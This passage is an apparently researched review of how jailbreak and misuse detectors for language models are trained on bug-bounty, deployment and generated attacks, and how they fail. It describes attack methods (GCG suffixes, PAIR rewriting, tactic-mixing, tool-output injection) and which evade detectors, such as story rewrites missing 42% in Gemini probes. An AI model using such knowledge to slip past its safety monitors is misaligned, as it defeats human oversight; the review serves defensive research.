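| GCG (suffix) | 80 | 10 (12.5%) | 69 (86.3%) |
| DSN against Vicuna (suffix) | 95 | 12 (12.6%) | 91 (95.8%) |
| DSN against Llama 2 (suffix) | 94 | 11 (11.7%) | 80 (85.1%) |
| PAIR (fluent rewriting) | 69 | 8 (11.6%) | 22 (31.9%) |
| All | 338 | 41 (12.1%) | 262 (77.5%) |

Suffix attacks account for 207 of the 221 additional misses. The headline figure is so high partly because four in five of the test attacks were suffix attacks. Programs wrote all 338 test attacks, so the result that 0DIN presents as evidence for human attackers comes from a test with no human-written attacks. The feed itself contains GCG-style suffix attacks, which its contributors presumably made by running a program.

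Silverstein and colleagues conclude that a bug bounty supplies something synthetic data does not, but this seems doubtful for suffix attacks. Researchers published GCG, a method for generating such attacks, in 2023, and a developer can use it to produce thousands of them. According to 0DIN's summary of the paper, Meta's detector Prompt Guard 2 missed only about 2% of the DSN suffix attacks, though it presumably never had access to 0DIN's feed. Evidently a detector can learn to recognise suffixes without a bounty, although Prompt Guard 2 missed about 80% of the PAIR attacks and so was no better overall.

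Surprisingly, the version without the feed missed these attacks, even though each states its harmful request in plain words. Perhaps training on 15,000 attacks from a single generator had taught the classifier to look for that generator's elaborate disguises. If so, the ablation shows the danger of relying on one generator, and adding a second might have fixed the problem as well as people did.

The choice of threshold also exaggerates the change. Both versions flagged prompts that scored above 0.5, but without the feed the scores fell, and false positives dropped from 9 of the 100 harmless prompts to 1. Silverstein and colleagues recognise that this drop is not an improvement, because the classifier had stopped flagging most prompts. A lower threshold would have recovered some of the missed attacks. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing jailbreak detectors at the same false-positive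 rate, either 5% or 1%.

AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so its fall shows that the classifier got worse. The fall also limits how much a new threshold could help. Suppose the version without the feed had a threshold low enough to flag 9 of the 100 harmless prompts, as the full version does. Every attack it caught would score above the other 91, so if it caught a share *t* of the attacks, its AUROC would be at least 0.91 × *t*. Its AUROC is 0.733, so *t* is at most 0.733 / 0.91, or about 81%. At the same false-positive rate, the classifier would therefore miss between 19% and 77.5% of the attacks without the feed, compared with 12.1% with it. The true figure is probably well above 19%, because reaching that minimum would take a very unusual pattern of scores.

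The best evidence that the classifier learned something more general from the feed is that removing the feed made it worse on fluent text. Misses on PAIR rose from 8 to 22. AUROC on WildGuard's test fell from 0.878 to 0.800, even though that test comes from the same family of generated prompts as WildJailbreak and the classifier still had all its WildJailbreak examples. Both versions started from a model that 0DIN had tuned to spot duplicate submissions to the feed, so the version "without the feed" had probably already learned something from it, and the ablation would then understate the feed's value.

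But Silverstein and colleagues trained each version only once, so nobody knows how much these numbers would vary between runs. They also removed the feed without replacing it, so the training data lost human authors, several types of attack and 3,426 examples all at once. We can't tell from the experiment which of these losses made the classifier worse.

The people who wrote these attacks were also working for a reward. 0DIN's terms forbid them to exploit a vulnerability for their own gain, and they earn the most for something new. A fraudster has no reason to be original and will repeat a method for as long as it works. The feed should therefore reveal new techniques well, but it is a poor guide to which attacks are common or what criminals ask for. It may also be less varied than its size suggests. 0DIN's product page, *SusFactor*, reports 874 verified submissions, so if the 3,426 texts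 come from these, each submission supplied about four on average.

0DIN sells the classifier and subscriptions to the feed, and advertises the ablation with the words "5% of the training data. 65 points of catch rate." Its documentation describes SusFactor as "primarily trained on real jailbreaks", although more than four-fifths of the attacks in the training set came from elsewhere. The paper is more careful than the advertising, since it reports the results for each type of attack and discloses that each version had only one run.

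### How to separate human authorship from coverage

A better experiment would separate the possible explanations by replacing the feed's attacks with the same number of other attacks. One version of the classifier would train on extra WildJailbreak attacks. Another would train on generated attacks of every type researchers had published by the date of the feed's snapshot, including suffixes. A third would train on generated attacks matched to the feed in type, topic and length, from a generator given descriptions of the feed's techniques but none of its texts.

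| Comparison | What a gap would measure |
|---|---|
| Extra WildJailbreak attacks against no replacement | The value of having more attacks |
| Generated attacks of all published types against extra WildJailbreak attacks | The value of wider coverage, which a developer could get without a bounty |
| Generated attacks matched to the feed against generated attacks of published types | The value of the techniques that bounty hunters discovered |
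| The feed itself against generated attacks matched to it | The value of attacks that people wrote themselves |

For the last comparison, the experimenters would first remove the suffix attacks from both sides, since programs write those. They would train each version several times with different random seeds, as Lin and colleagues did with five runs per dataset, and report the spread. They would set each version's threshold to give the same false-positive rate on the same ordinary traffic.

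The test attacks matter as much. JailbreakBench can show whether generated suffixes repair the damage, but testing the effect of human authorship requires attacks written by people. These could come from later bounty reports by contributors who supplied none of the training data, so that variants of one person's trick don't appear in both the training and test sets. Ideally, the test set would also include confirmed attacks from a company's investigations.

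The existing results suggest that generated suffix attacks would recover most of the loss on JailbreakBench. They are much weaker evidence on whether people's own wording helps against fluent attacks, where the whole difference so far is 14 prompts. SusFactor is small enough that a few dozen training runs should be affordable. 0DIN is in the best position to run them, because its *Jailbreak Feed* provides the prompts only to paying subscribers.

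## The case for combining real and generated data

Few developers train a detector on a single kind of data. Even SusFactor got most of its training attacks from a generator. Supporters of combining real and generated attacks argue that generated attacks can cover every rule in a policy, and that real ones add aims and wording the generator's designers didn't think of.

Developers combine real and generated data in at least three ways. In pooling, they put every available attack into one training set. In seeding, they give a generator some real attacks to imitate and train the detector on the imitations. In pairing, they take harmless examples from real traffic, where they are plentiful, and get attacks from experts or a generator. Many projects use more than one of these methods at once.

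### Pooling every attack

Pooling the two kinds of data is the simplest method, but real attacks tend to make up a small part of the pool. The training data for WildGuard, Rao and colleagues' detector, includes about 25,000 harmful prompts without a model's response. Language models wrote 21,740 of them, paid annotators wrote 2,130, and only 944 came from real chatbot users.

Those 944 are also an odd sample, because Rao and colleagues used OpenAI's moderation tool to decide which real prompts were harmful. The tool could pick out only attacks it already recognised, and any it missed could have entered the pool labelled as harmless.

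Choi and colleagues built a pool with the opposite proportions for ExpGuard, their detector for finance, medicine and law. About two-thirds of its 56,653 training examples came from real conversations and human-written safety datasets. They generated the rest to cover specialist terms that a general detector may misinterpret. In finance, for example, a "haircut" is a reduction in the value that a lender assigns to an asset, to allow for risk. Someone who asks how to hide large haircuts is asking for help misleading investors, but a general detector may treat the request as a question about hair.

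Public chat logs contain few harmful requests that draw on specialist knowledge. Choi and colleagues therefore collected technical terms from Wikipedia and kept 2,646 after a language model, and then three people, removed the irrelevant ones. GPT-4o wrote harmful prompts around each term, using the Wikipedia summary as background. This is a good use of generation because it adds questions a specialist could ask to real data that covers what people commonly ask.

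### Real attacks as seeds

Seeding is meant to get more out of each real attack. *WildTeaming at Scale*, the best-known early example, started with two public collections of chatbot conversations and kept the conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged. It then removed simple requests by sending each prompt to a model with light safety training and keeping only the prompts that still got a harmful answer. This left about 16,850 prompts.

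The authors read about 200 of these prompts and listed 35 tactics that people had used to disguise a request. GPT-4 then split every prompt in the set into a plain request and its disguises, and described any tactic not yet on the list. It found 105,438 instances of tactics, which a clustering program grouped into 5,688 distinct tactics.

A language model made each new attack by rewriting a plain harmful request to use two to seven of these tactics. Two filters removed results that had drifted off topic or become harmless. The same procedure turned harmless requests into harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. The resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, contains 82,728 disguised harmful prompts and 78,706 disguised harmless ones, along with about 50,000 plain prompts of each kind.

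The real seeds made the attacks more varied, but not much more powerful. Against the model Vicuna, the seeded method eventually found a working attack for 93.1% of harmful requests, compared with 94.3% for PAIR, which has no real seeds. Both methods then had 30 tries per request to find up to five distinct working attacks. Averaged over targets of one to five distinct attacks, the seeded method succeeded 88.1% of the time and PAIR 59.5%. Variety matters more than power for training a detector, because a detector gains little from many versions of the same attack.

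*WildTeaming at Scale* used its data to teach language models to refuse, but Rao and colleagues used the same method for WildGuard, and SusFactor's developers drew on WildJailbreak. A developer can also seed a generator with very few attacks. In *Rapid Response* (2024), a language model reads an observed jailbreak, summarises its strategy and writes more attacks that use the same strategy. *Rapid Response* trained a detector on these attacks and harmless prompts from WildChat, and set the detector's threshold so that the system refused no more than before. The defence generally improved with more observed examples of each strategy.

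Seeding a generator with real data makes only the seeded parts of an attack more realistic, a limit that a large output can hide. The tactics in WildJailbreak came from real users, and a generator can recombine them. But GPT-4 wrote the plain requests by working through 13 categories of risk, so they may not reflect what real users want. A developer who also wanted realistic aims would have to seed the requests too.

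### Real harmless traffic with constructed attacks

Combining real and generated data suits a company with a large service and few confirmed attacks, which describes most AI companies. Kramár and colleagues built the most fully documented example, a set of probes for Gemini that detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

The training set has only 3,175 examples. Ordinary prompts make up 1,206 of them, drawn from the traffic of one Google product and from data used to train Gemini. Another 1,928 are short cybersecurity prompts that experts curated and labelled. These appear as attacks in the published list, but the number apparently includes the experts' hard negatives. The other 41 are generated multi-turn conversations.

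Kramár and colleagues tested the probes on nine sets, four of which had no counterpart in the training data. The right-hand column shows the errors of the probe they selected for further work.

| Test set | Origin | Similar examples in training | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Coding requests from a different Google product | Yes | Flagged 0.7% |
| Hard negatives | Security experts | Yes | Flagged 6.71% |
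| Harmless security conversations | Generated | Yes | Flagged 11.48% |
| Very long harmless prompts | Real coding requests, padded with public code | No | Flagged 1.23% |
| Short attacks | Security experts | Yes | Missed 8.58% |
| Attacks that build up over several turns | Generated | Yes | Missed 26.25% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | Harmful requests, padded with public code | No | Missed 3.03% |
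| Pre-existing jailbreaks | A program applied published tricks to the experts' attacks | No | Missed 2.41% |
| Narrative attacks | Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the experts' attacks as stories | No | Missed 42.46% |

To choose a threshold, they gave each kind of error a weight: 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. The validation data contained only ordinary prompts and short attacks, so the quantity to minimise was

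(50 × false-positive rate + 5 × miss rate) / 55

With these weights, lowering the threshold is worthwhile if each additional percentage point of false alarms adds more than ten points of recall. On the hypothetical day with 100,000 conversations and 100 attacks, the break-even point is about 1,000 more false alarms for ten more attacks caught. Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, but the probes then missed far too many.

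Real traffic made it possible to measure false alarms on the sort of prompts the probe would run on. The training and test prompts also came from different products, which made the test harder. The 0.7% false-alarm rate is therefore better evidence about deployment than a rate measured on generated harmless prompts would be.

The attack results are harder to interpret, because the probe had seen neither pre-existing jailbreaks nor narrative attacks in training, yet it missed 2.41% of the jailbreaks and 42.46% of the narrative attacks (183 of 431). Many published jailbreaks add something to a request but leave its wording in place, so a probe that detects the request can still catch it, whereas a story replaces the wording. Kramár and colleagues had a language model check that Gemini's answers were still harmful, which makes it less likely that the missed stories had lost their harmful purpose.

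Better training data might not be the only remedy. The selected probe averages its scores over short stretches of text and takes the highest average. When Kramár and colleagues replaced this rule with one based on the highest-scoring single tokens, the probe missed only 22.97% of the narrative attacks, but it flagged 12.75% of the hard negatives, almost twice as many as before. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given written instructions and no training on these examples, missed 20.65% of the narrative attacks.

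### How much weight the real examples should get

A developer with 100 real attacks and 10,000 generated ones has to decide how much weight to give each real attack. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) addresses this problem, using the example of a spam filter trained on one group of people's email and then used on someone else's. It proves limits on how much worse such a filter can do on the new email.

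Applied to a detector that learns from generated data and works on deployment traffic, their first result is that, with high probability,

deployment error ≤ error on generated data + ½*D* + *λ* + sampling term

Here *D* measures how much real and generated data differ for detectors of the type in use. Any two such detectors disagree on some fraction of the generated data and some fraction of the real data. *D* is twice the largest difference between those fractions across all pairs of detectors. The sampling term accounts for the developer having to estimate *D* from a limited number of examples.

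*λ* is the lowest total error, on generated plus real data, that any single detector of this type can achieve. It is large when the same requests are labeled differently in the two datasets. In the bank example, a generator might label every request to remove the warnings as harmful, while most people who send that request in deployment might be honest trainers. No single detector could then classify those requests accurately in both the generated and the real data.

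A developer can estimate *D* without knowing which examples are harmful, by training a classifier to tell real examples from generated ones. If the classifier does no better than chance, the estimate is 0. If it classifies 90% of each kind correctly, the estimate is 2 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.1) = 1.6, and ½*D* adds 0.8 to the bound. The guarantee is then nearly useless, since it allows an error rate of 80% or more on deployment traffic. The detector could still work well, because the classifier may be relying on differences unrelated to harm, such as spelling mistakes.

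*λ* is harder to estimate because that requires labelled real examples. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of those would not need the other data.

Their second result covers training on a mixture. Let *b* be the share of training examples that are real, and let *a* be the weight that they get in the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

loss = *a* × error on real examples + (1 − *a*) × error on generated examples

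When *a* equals *b*, every example counts equally. With some constants simplified, the bound for the detector that minimises this loss is

deployment error ≤ lowest possible error + *C* × √(*a*²/*b* + (1 − *a*)²/(1 − *b*)) + 2(1 − *a*) × *M*

*C* falls as the total number of examples grows and rises as the detector becomes more flexible. *M* is the mismatch between the real and generated data, which combines ½*D*, *λ* and the allowance for estimating *D*. Suppose 1% of the examples are real, so *b* = 0.01.

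| Weight *a* on real data | Weight of one real example, relative to one generated example | Factor on *C* | 1 − *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 99 | 5.03 | 0.50 |
| 1 | Generated examples ignored | 10 | 0 |

A higher weight on the real examples makes the training data more like deployment, which shrinks the mismatch term. But the detector then depends on fewer examples and is more likely to learn their incidental features, such as one gang's favourite phrases. At *a* = 1, the developer discards 99% of the data, and the sampling term is ten times as large.

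The first step away from equal weights adds little to the bound. Raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.1 adds 0.35*C* and removes 0.18*M*, so it lowers the bound if the mismatch, *M*, is more than about twice *C*. Raising it further to 0.5 adds another 3.68*C* and removes 0.8*M*, which lowers the bound only if *M* is more than 4.6 times *C*.

With enough real examples, the best weight on real data is 1. In an example from Ben-David and colleagues, a simple classifier uses 1,600 word features and the mismatch is 0.715. Once the classifier has about 3,130 real examples, adding other data makes the error bound worse, even if the supply is unlimited. More real data keeps reducing the error, but generated data cannot reduce it below a limit set by the mismatch.

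The theory was tested on Amazon reviews, using a classifier that labelled clothing reviews as positive or negative after training partly on reviews of other products. The classifier made more mistakes when the other products were less like clothing, and the best weight on clothing reviews rose as the number of clothing reviews increased. The weight that minimised the theory's bound on error also gave a low error in practice. But the bounds were far too loose to predict the error rates, so the theory is more useful for choosing whether to raise or lower the weight than for choosing how much to change it.

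Applying the theorem to misuse detectors calls for further caution because it counts all errors together. At a base rate of 0.1%, a detector that never flags anything has an error of only 0.1%, so a developer would have to reweight the errors, much as Kramár and colleagues did. The theorem also assumes that the examples are independent. Conversations from one fraud network are not independent, so a hundred of them are worth much less than a hundred attacks by different people.

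The bound may also understate what a few real examples can do. Only about 2% of the WildGuard training items came from real users. If all items were weighted equally, adding these would barely change the bound, yet removing them lowered F1 on ToxicChat by ten points. Presumably a large language model can learn how real users write from a small number of examples without losing what it learned from the generated ones.

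The formula also helps compare ways of combining data. Pooling gives real data some weight, which developers can increase by sampling it more often. Seeding is meant to reduce *M* by making the generated attacks more realistic. Pairing removes the mismatch from the harmless examples but not from the attacks. In an extension to several sources, Ben-David and colleagues show that the relevant distance is between deployment data and the whole mixture. Several generators that produce different kinds of attacks can therefore be a better substitute for real attackers than the best generator alone.

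### Learning the source instead of the attack

The main objection to combining real and generated data is that the detector can learn to recognise the source of an example instead of the attack, and testing on data from the same sources would not reveal this.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how far this sort of test can mislead. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total. The attacks include jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and prompt injections hidden in emails or in the output of software tools. The harmless prompts include emails from the energy company Enron and general questions. Most of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so anything that identifies one of those datasets also reveals whether the prompt is an attack.

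Fomin trained simple probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. In ordinary cross-validation, where each test prompt came from a dataset that also appeared in training, the AUROC was 0.996. Fomin then left out one dataset at a time, trained on the others and tested on the missing one, and the AUROC fell to 0.912. (Two closely related datasets counted as one.) Probes on three other models lost between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

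Some failures were much larger than the average. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of the Enron emails in the test when its training data included Enron emails, and 17.4% when it didn't. It caught 90.8% of AdvBench attacks after training without that dataset, but only 42.8% of HarmBench attacks, although both datasets consist largely of direct harmful requests.

Another classifier correctly identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, compared with about 14% for always guessing the largest dataset. This is essentially the test that Ben-David and colleagues proposed for estimating *D*, and the result shows that a probe can easily tell the datasets apart.

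But it doesn't prove that the probe relied on those differences. Fomin identified 14 features that seemed to work only because of particular datasets, and removing them changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points. Fomin suggests that other features may carry the same information. Part of the drop could also occur because leaving out the password dataset removes every example of password extraction from training, so the probe is tested on a new kind of attack as well as a new source.

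Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, found a larger drop with detectors that need less compute and mostly count words and short strings of letters. They collected jailbreaks and harmful requests from nine sources. When the training and test data both included all nine, the best of these detectors scored within a point of a fine-tuned two-billion-parameter model. When the detectors were trained on four sources and tested on the other five, none reached an F1 of 0.44. About 97% of the test prompts were attacks, so flagging every prompt would have scored 0.98.

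The held-out sources include AdvBench and HarmBench, whose requests are plainly worded, whereas the training data came mostly from jailbreak collections. The detectors had probably learned to recognise jailbreak techniques rather than the harmful requests they hide. SusFactor may have had the same problem when its developers removed the bug-bounty attacks.

These failures are especially bad in a chain of detectors. The low-compute detector classified 72% of the held-out attacks as harmless with high confidence, so it would not have passed them on to a better one.

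### Taking both classes from every source

The obvious way to keep a detector from using an example's source to predict its label is to take both attacks and harmless examples from every source, in similar proportions. WildJailbreak follows this principle, since the same models and tactics produced both its harmful and its harmless disguised prompts. The hard negatives in the Gemini data also follow it, since they came from the same experts as the attacks.

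*WildTeaming at Scale* shows how much harmless examples can matter. It compares a language model trained on all of WildJailbreak with one trained only on the dataset's harmful prompts. The model trained without harmless examples refused 54.4% of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, while the other refused 1.6%. The first had learned to refuse prompts because they looked like jailbreaks. Both models were chatbots learning when to refuse, but a detector could easily learn the same mistake.

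Fomin's results suggest that balance is not enough. Five of the datasets mix attacks and harmless prompts, not counting one that is 95% attacks. Accuracy on those five was still 12.5 points lower when the tested dataset was left out of training. A generator can write attacks in one style and harmless requests in another, so a detector trained on balanced data can still learn the generator's style. This isn't a clean test of whether balance is enough, though, because the probe also trained on all the one-sided datasets. Nobody in these studies trained a detector only on balanced sources and then tested it on a new source.

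Balancing harmful and harmless examples is also hard with real data. A company can take millions of harmless prompts from its traffic, but for biological weapons it has no confirmed attacks. If it generates the attacks, it can use the same generator to paraphrase some of the harmless prompts, so that machine-written text appears in both classes. The detector would then be less likely to flag text for the generator's style, but its training data would still contain no attacks in a real attacker's words.

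Researchers have developed several methods to stop a classifier from relying on the source of its data. Fomin tried seven, six on Llama and one on Google's Gemma 3 27B, and measured the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on datasets left out of training.

| Method | Change |
|---|---|
| Train the detector so that a second classifier can't tell the datasets apart | +0.4 |
| Delete the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
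| Give each dataset the same total weight | −1.0 |
| Reduce the weight of large datasets less strongly | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance attacks and harmless prompts within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Switch off features that depend on particular datasets (Gemma) | +0.7 |

None came close to making up the loss. Fomin did not try every setting, so better tuning might recover more. It is unsurprising that balancing failed, since changing the weights can't add harmless prompts to a dataset that has none.

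Deleting the directions that identify the dataset was the most informative attempt. Deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference, so the ones that identify the dataset must also help to identify attacks. Deleting them raised accuracy by 21.4 points on a set of malicious emails but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, where the attacks arrive in the output of software tools. That format identifies the dataset but is probably also a useful sign of this kind of attack, so the deletion removes both signals.

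No method reliably prevents the problem, so developers need to test for it, most directly by leaving whole sources out of the training data. The Gemini tests do this for ordinary traffic, which came from a different product. They do it less well for attacks, because the short attacks, the pre-existing jailbreaks and the narrative attacks all began as requests in the same experts' collection. The tests therefore can't measure how well the probe would do on requests that someone else thought of.

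## Whether detectors trained on generated attacks work on deployment traffic

The simplest test of whether generated attacks are good enough is to train a detector on them and run it on conversations from deployment. Few developers have published such a test. In the most informative one, Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI trained two versions of their cyber-misuse probe on similar amounts of data. They trained one only on generated conversations and the other on a mixture that also included conversations from deployment and from outside vendors.

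### How Reflection AI produced its data

Alfano and colleagues chose objectives for the attacks by working through two public catalogues of hacking techniques, MITRE ATT&CK and HackTricks. They drew the line between harmless and harmful use separately for each technique. Writing a patch is always harmless and stealing passwords is always harmful, but scanning a network is harmful only if the user means to attack it. They took some objectives from vendors' conversations and generated others.

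For each objective, they described a setting, such as a power plant's server, in ordinary language. In some cases they built the setting in an isolated container and ran the target model's commands there. In others, a language model made up the output of each command. This costs less, but the outputs can contradict one another in a long session.

The attacking model then worked towards the objective. It could send messages, alter a tool's output before the target read it, or restart the target under different developer instructions. Within 256 queries, it got Beam to break the cyber policy on 84 of 100 harmful objectives. PAIR, the older rewriting method, succeeded on 54. The final collection includes attacks from both, plus some from simpler methods to add variety.

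Alfano and colleagues don't explain which service the deployment conversations came from or how they chose them. The conversations can't be a random sample of traffic, because 1,459 of the 3,277 in the test set (45%) contain something labelled harmful. The vendor conversations are sessions with AI agents from Gray Swan, a security company, and single exchanges about cybersecurity from Handshake. Many of these are presumably solicited attacks.

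### Partial AUROC

Alfano and colleagues compared the two versions by partial AUROC, which counts only the thresholds with a false-positive rate of 10% or less. Take the graph of recall against false-positive rate, and let *A* be the area under the curve between false-positive rates of 0 and 0.1. Then

partial AUROC = ½ × (1 + (*A* − 0.005) / 0.095)

A detector that guesses at random has an area of 0.005 and a perfect one has an area of 0.1. The formula converts these areas to 0.5 and 1, the same values the two detectors would get with ordinary AUROC.

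This rescaling makes differences look smaller than they are. Dividing *A* by 0.1 gives the average recall over the same range of false-positive rates, which is easier to interpret. For example, a partial AUROC of 0.7 means the detector catches about 43% of attacks on average over that range.

### Generated-only and mixed training

The generated-only version trained on 325,469 labelled passages and the mixed version on 316,228. A passage is a single request, action or explanation within a conversation. The table gives each version's partial AUROC, with the implied average recall in brackets.

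| Test conversations | Generated-only training | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|
| Generated (2,145) | 0.937 (88%) | 0.930 (87%) |
| Deployment and vendor (4,137) | 0.698 (43%) | 0.836 (69%) |

Mixed training raised the score on deployment and vendor conversations by 0.138, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.127 to 0.148, and lowered the score on generated conversations by 0.007. Two other probe designs showed the same pattern, with gains of 0.127 and 0.088. A developer who had tested only on generated conversations would have chosen the version that scored lower on deployment and vendor conversations.

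The mixed training set appears to be a random subset of the whole collection. If so, only about a third of it was generated, and the mixed version was trained on roughly 100,000 generated passages, compared with 325,469 for the other version. It still did almost as well on generated tests, so beyond the first 100,000 or so, more conversations from the same generator would have added very little.

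Even after mixed training, the probe did worse on deployment and vendor conversations than on generated ones. So did the final probe, which was trained on all the data, more than half of it from deployment. At the strict 1% threshold, the final probe flagged 92.1% of the harmful generated conversations but only 72.7% of the harmful deployment ones. It also raised more false alarms on deployment conversations (1.3%, against 0.2% on generated ones). At the looser 5% threshold, it flagged 97.8% of the harmful generated conversations and 92.5% of the harmful deployment ones.

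Deployment conversations therefore seem to be harder to classify whatever the training data, so generated training data may not explain all of the drop in a detector's score in deployment. In the comparison above, the gap between the two test sets was 0.239 after generated-only training and 0.094 after mixed training, so changing the sources of the training data closed about three-fifths of it.

### Changing the generator's settings

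Alfano and colleagues also varied the generated conversations. A probe trained on sessions with simulated tools scored 0.892 on sessions where the tools really ran, compared with 0.903 for a probe trained on sessions with real tools. The difference could be due to chance. Training on direct requests and testing on adversarial ones lowered the score by 0.007, and the reverse lowered it by 0.001.

Scores fell most when the training conversations came from a different model than the test conversations. A probe trained on conversations with DeepSeek V4.1 scored 0.897 on conversations with Beam, while one trained on conversations with Beam scored 0.926.

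These results suggest that simulated tools, which are cheaper, work nearly as well as real ones in such a generator. They also narrow down the possible reasons for the much larger loss on deployment and vendor conversations. All the generated sessions, whatever their tools or tone, came from one stock of objectives and one attacking system. Real users' aims, and the ordinary work around them, probably differ from those in the generated sessions by more than real tools differ from simulated ones.

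### Missing comparisons

The experiment has no detector trained only on deployment data, so we can't tell whether the generated conversations in the mixture improved performance on deployment traffic.

The generated-only version was also trained without real harmless conversations. Partial AUROC falls when harmless conversations score too high as well as when attacks score too low, so part of the loss may come from false alarms on ordinary work. A company with a running service could avoid this by taking harmless examples from its own traffic, as Kramár and colleagues did for Gemini. A version trained on generated attacks and real harmless conversations would best represent what developers do, and it might lose much less than 0.138.

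The published comparison pools deployment and vendor conversations. About four in five of the test conversations came from deployment, but some of the gain could still come from attacks solicited from vendors. The vendors also supplied some of the objectives for the generated attacks, which may have helped the version trained only on those attacks on vendor conversations.

The mixed version had an advantage because its training data came from the same deployment and vendors as the test data, though no conversation appeared in both. The gain of 0.138 therefore reflects the value of data from the deployment where the detector will be used. Attacks on another company's model would probably help less, since Fomin's probes performed much worse on datasets they had not trained on. The same model-based process also labelled all the data, so the mixed version could learn how that process tends to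 judge deployment conversations as well as what misuse looks like in them.

### Prompt-injection detectors in agent tasks

Detectors of indirect prompt injection, in which the injected text sits in an email or web page that an AI agent will read, offer a second test. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, studied two detectors that measure a model's attention, meaning how strongly it draws on each earlier token when it produces the next one. A model has many attention heads, each of which distributes its attention differently. For each head, they calculated

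focus score = attention to the user's instruction / (attention to the instruction + attention to the data)

Attention Tracker, an existing detector, relies on the assumption that an injected command pulls attention away from the user's instruction. It selects the attention heads whose focus scores clearly drop during an attack and averages those scores. Kawasaki and Lee's alternative, AttnDA, weights every head by how well it separates attacks from harmless inputs, so it can also use heads whose focus scores rise.

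Both detectors were first tuned on examples generated by GPT-4 and then trained again on data from each test benchmark. The table shows the average AUROC over five small language models.

| Test set | Attention Tracker, generated data | AttnDA, generated data | Attention Tracker, same benchmark | AttnDA, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (short, single prompts) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
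| LLMail-Inject (emails from an attack competition) | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent (output of software tools) | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo (banking and Slack tasks) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

When trained on generated data, both detectors did well on short prompts but little better than chance on AgentDojo, where the attacks are inside long, structured tool outputs. Training on AgentDojo itself made AttnDA work there, but not Attention Tracker. In the one model that Kawasaki and Lee examined in detail, focus on the user's instruction rose under attack in 42% of the attention heads. Attention Tracker discards all of these heads, so training on AgentDojo couldn't help it much.

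Machine-written attacks don't explain this failure. The detectors tuned on GPT-4's examples did fairly well on the competition emails. Human competitors wrote those emails, but for a different setting from AgentDojo's, and when Kawasaki and Lee trained on them instead, the scores on AgentDojo were 0.53 and 0.62, no better than with generated data.

The AgentDojo figures are rough, since Kawasaki and Lee had only 51 examples in total for training and testing. AgentDojo is also a benchmark, and live traffic could differ from AgentDojo as much as AgentDojo differs from short prompts.

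### Generated records in network intrusion detection

Network security has an older version of this problem. An intrusion detector classifies connections between computers from measurements such as duration and bytes sent per second. In *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Vela and Pellicer (2026) trained the same classifier on real records, generated records and both, and tested it on real records. The scores are F1 averaged over the attack and harmless classes.

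| Dataset | Real only | Generated only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Kitsune | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.96 |

On CICIDS2017, Vela and Pellicer's main dataset, training on generated records worked almost as well as training on real ones, and mixing the two gave the worst result. They blame careless mixing. Harmless records made up about 78% of the mixture but 60% of the generated-only set, which may have biased the classifier towards calling traffic harmless. This is plausible, but they report no run with the proportions corrected.

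The result reversed on the other two datasets, where training only on generated attacks failed badly and training on the mixture matched training on real data. On Kitsune, the generated-only classifier flagged nearly everything, so it caught every attack but was only 26% accurate. Vela and Pellicer suggest that generation works when each record has at least about 30 numerical measurements. CICIDS2017 has 78 features and Kitsune has 7, but generation also failed on UNSW-NB15, which has 45, and three datasets are too few to establish a rule.

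They also measured how closely the generated records matched the real ones, one feature at a time. The match was closest on Kitsune, where the resulting detector was worst. Generated data can evidently reproduce each feature separately and still lose the combinations of features that distinguish an attack.

The success on CICIDS2017 provides limited support for training misuse detectors on generated attacks. The generator learned from real attack records and produced similar ones, so the method needs data that developers of misuse detectors often lack. It is closer to seeding a language model with real jailbreaks than to generating attacks from a policy.

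### Why some generated data transfers

Across these results, generated data works when it covers the conditions of the test, and human authorship alone doesn't supply that coverage. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) provides the best evidence, partly because it includes the comparison missing from Reflection AI's study. Checkervarty trained probes to recognise high-stakes situations, replies that could harm someone, and replies that follow the user's instruction, and tested them on 14 sets of conversations.

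Probes trained on examples from the same source as a test set reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Probes trained on examples that a language model had written to fit a description of that test set levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96 as more examples were added. The score rose by up to 0.23 when a language model read samples from the test set's source and wrote new prompts for the generator. Automated red teaming never did better than the best of the ordinary prompts.

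Some of the examples from the matching source contain templated refusals, and others contain text that a language model had rewritten, so not all of them are natural conversations. They were the best training data because they came from the same source as the test.

Leaving one kind of conversation out of the generated training data hurt some probes much more than others. When tested on the kind left out, the high-stakes probes still got 95% of the improvement they got from the complete generated data, while the instruction-following probes got only two-thirds. Nobody has run this test on cyber misuse, but a developer could do so without deployment data by training on one kind of generated attack and testing on the others. A poor result would suggest that the detector needs training examples of each kind.

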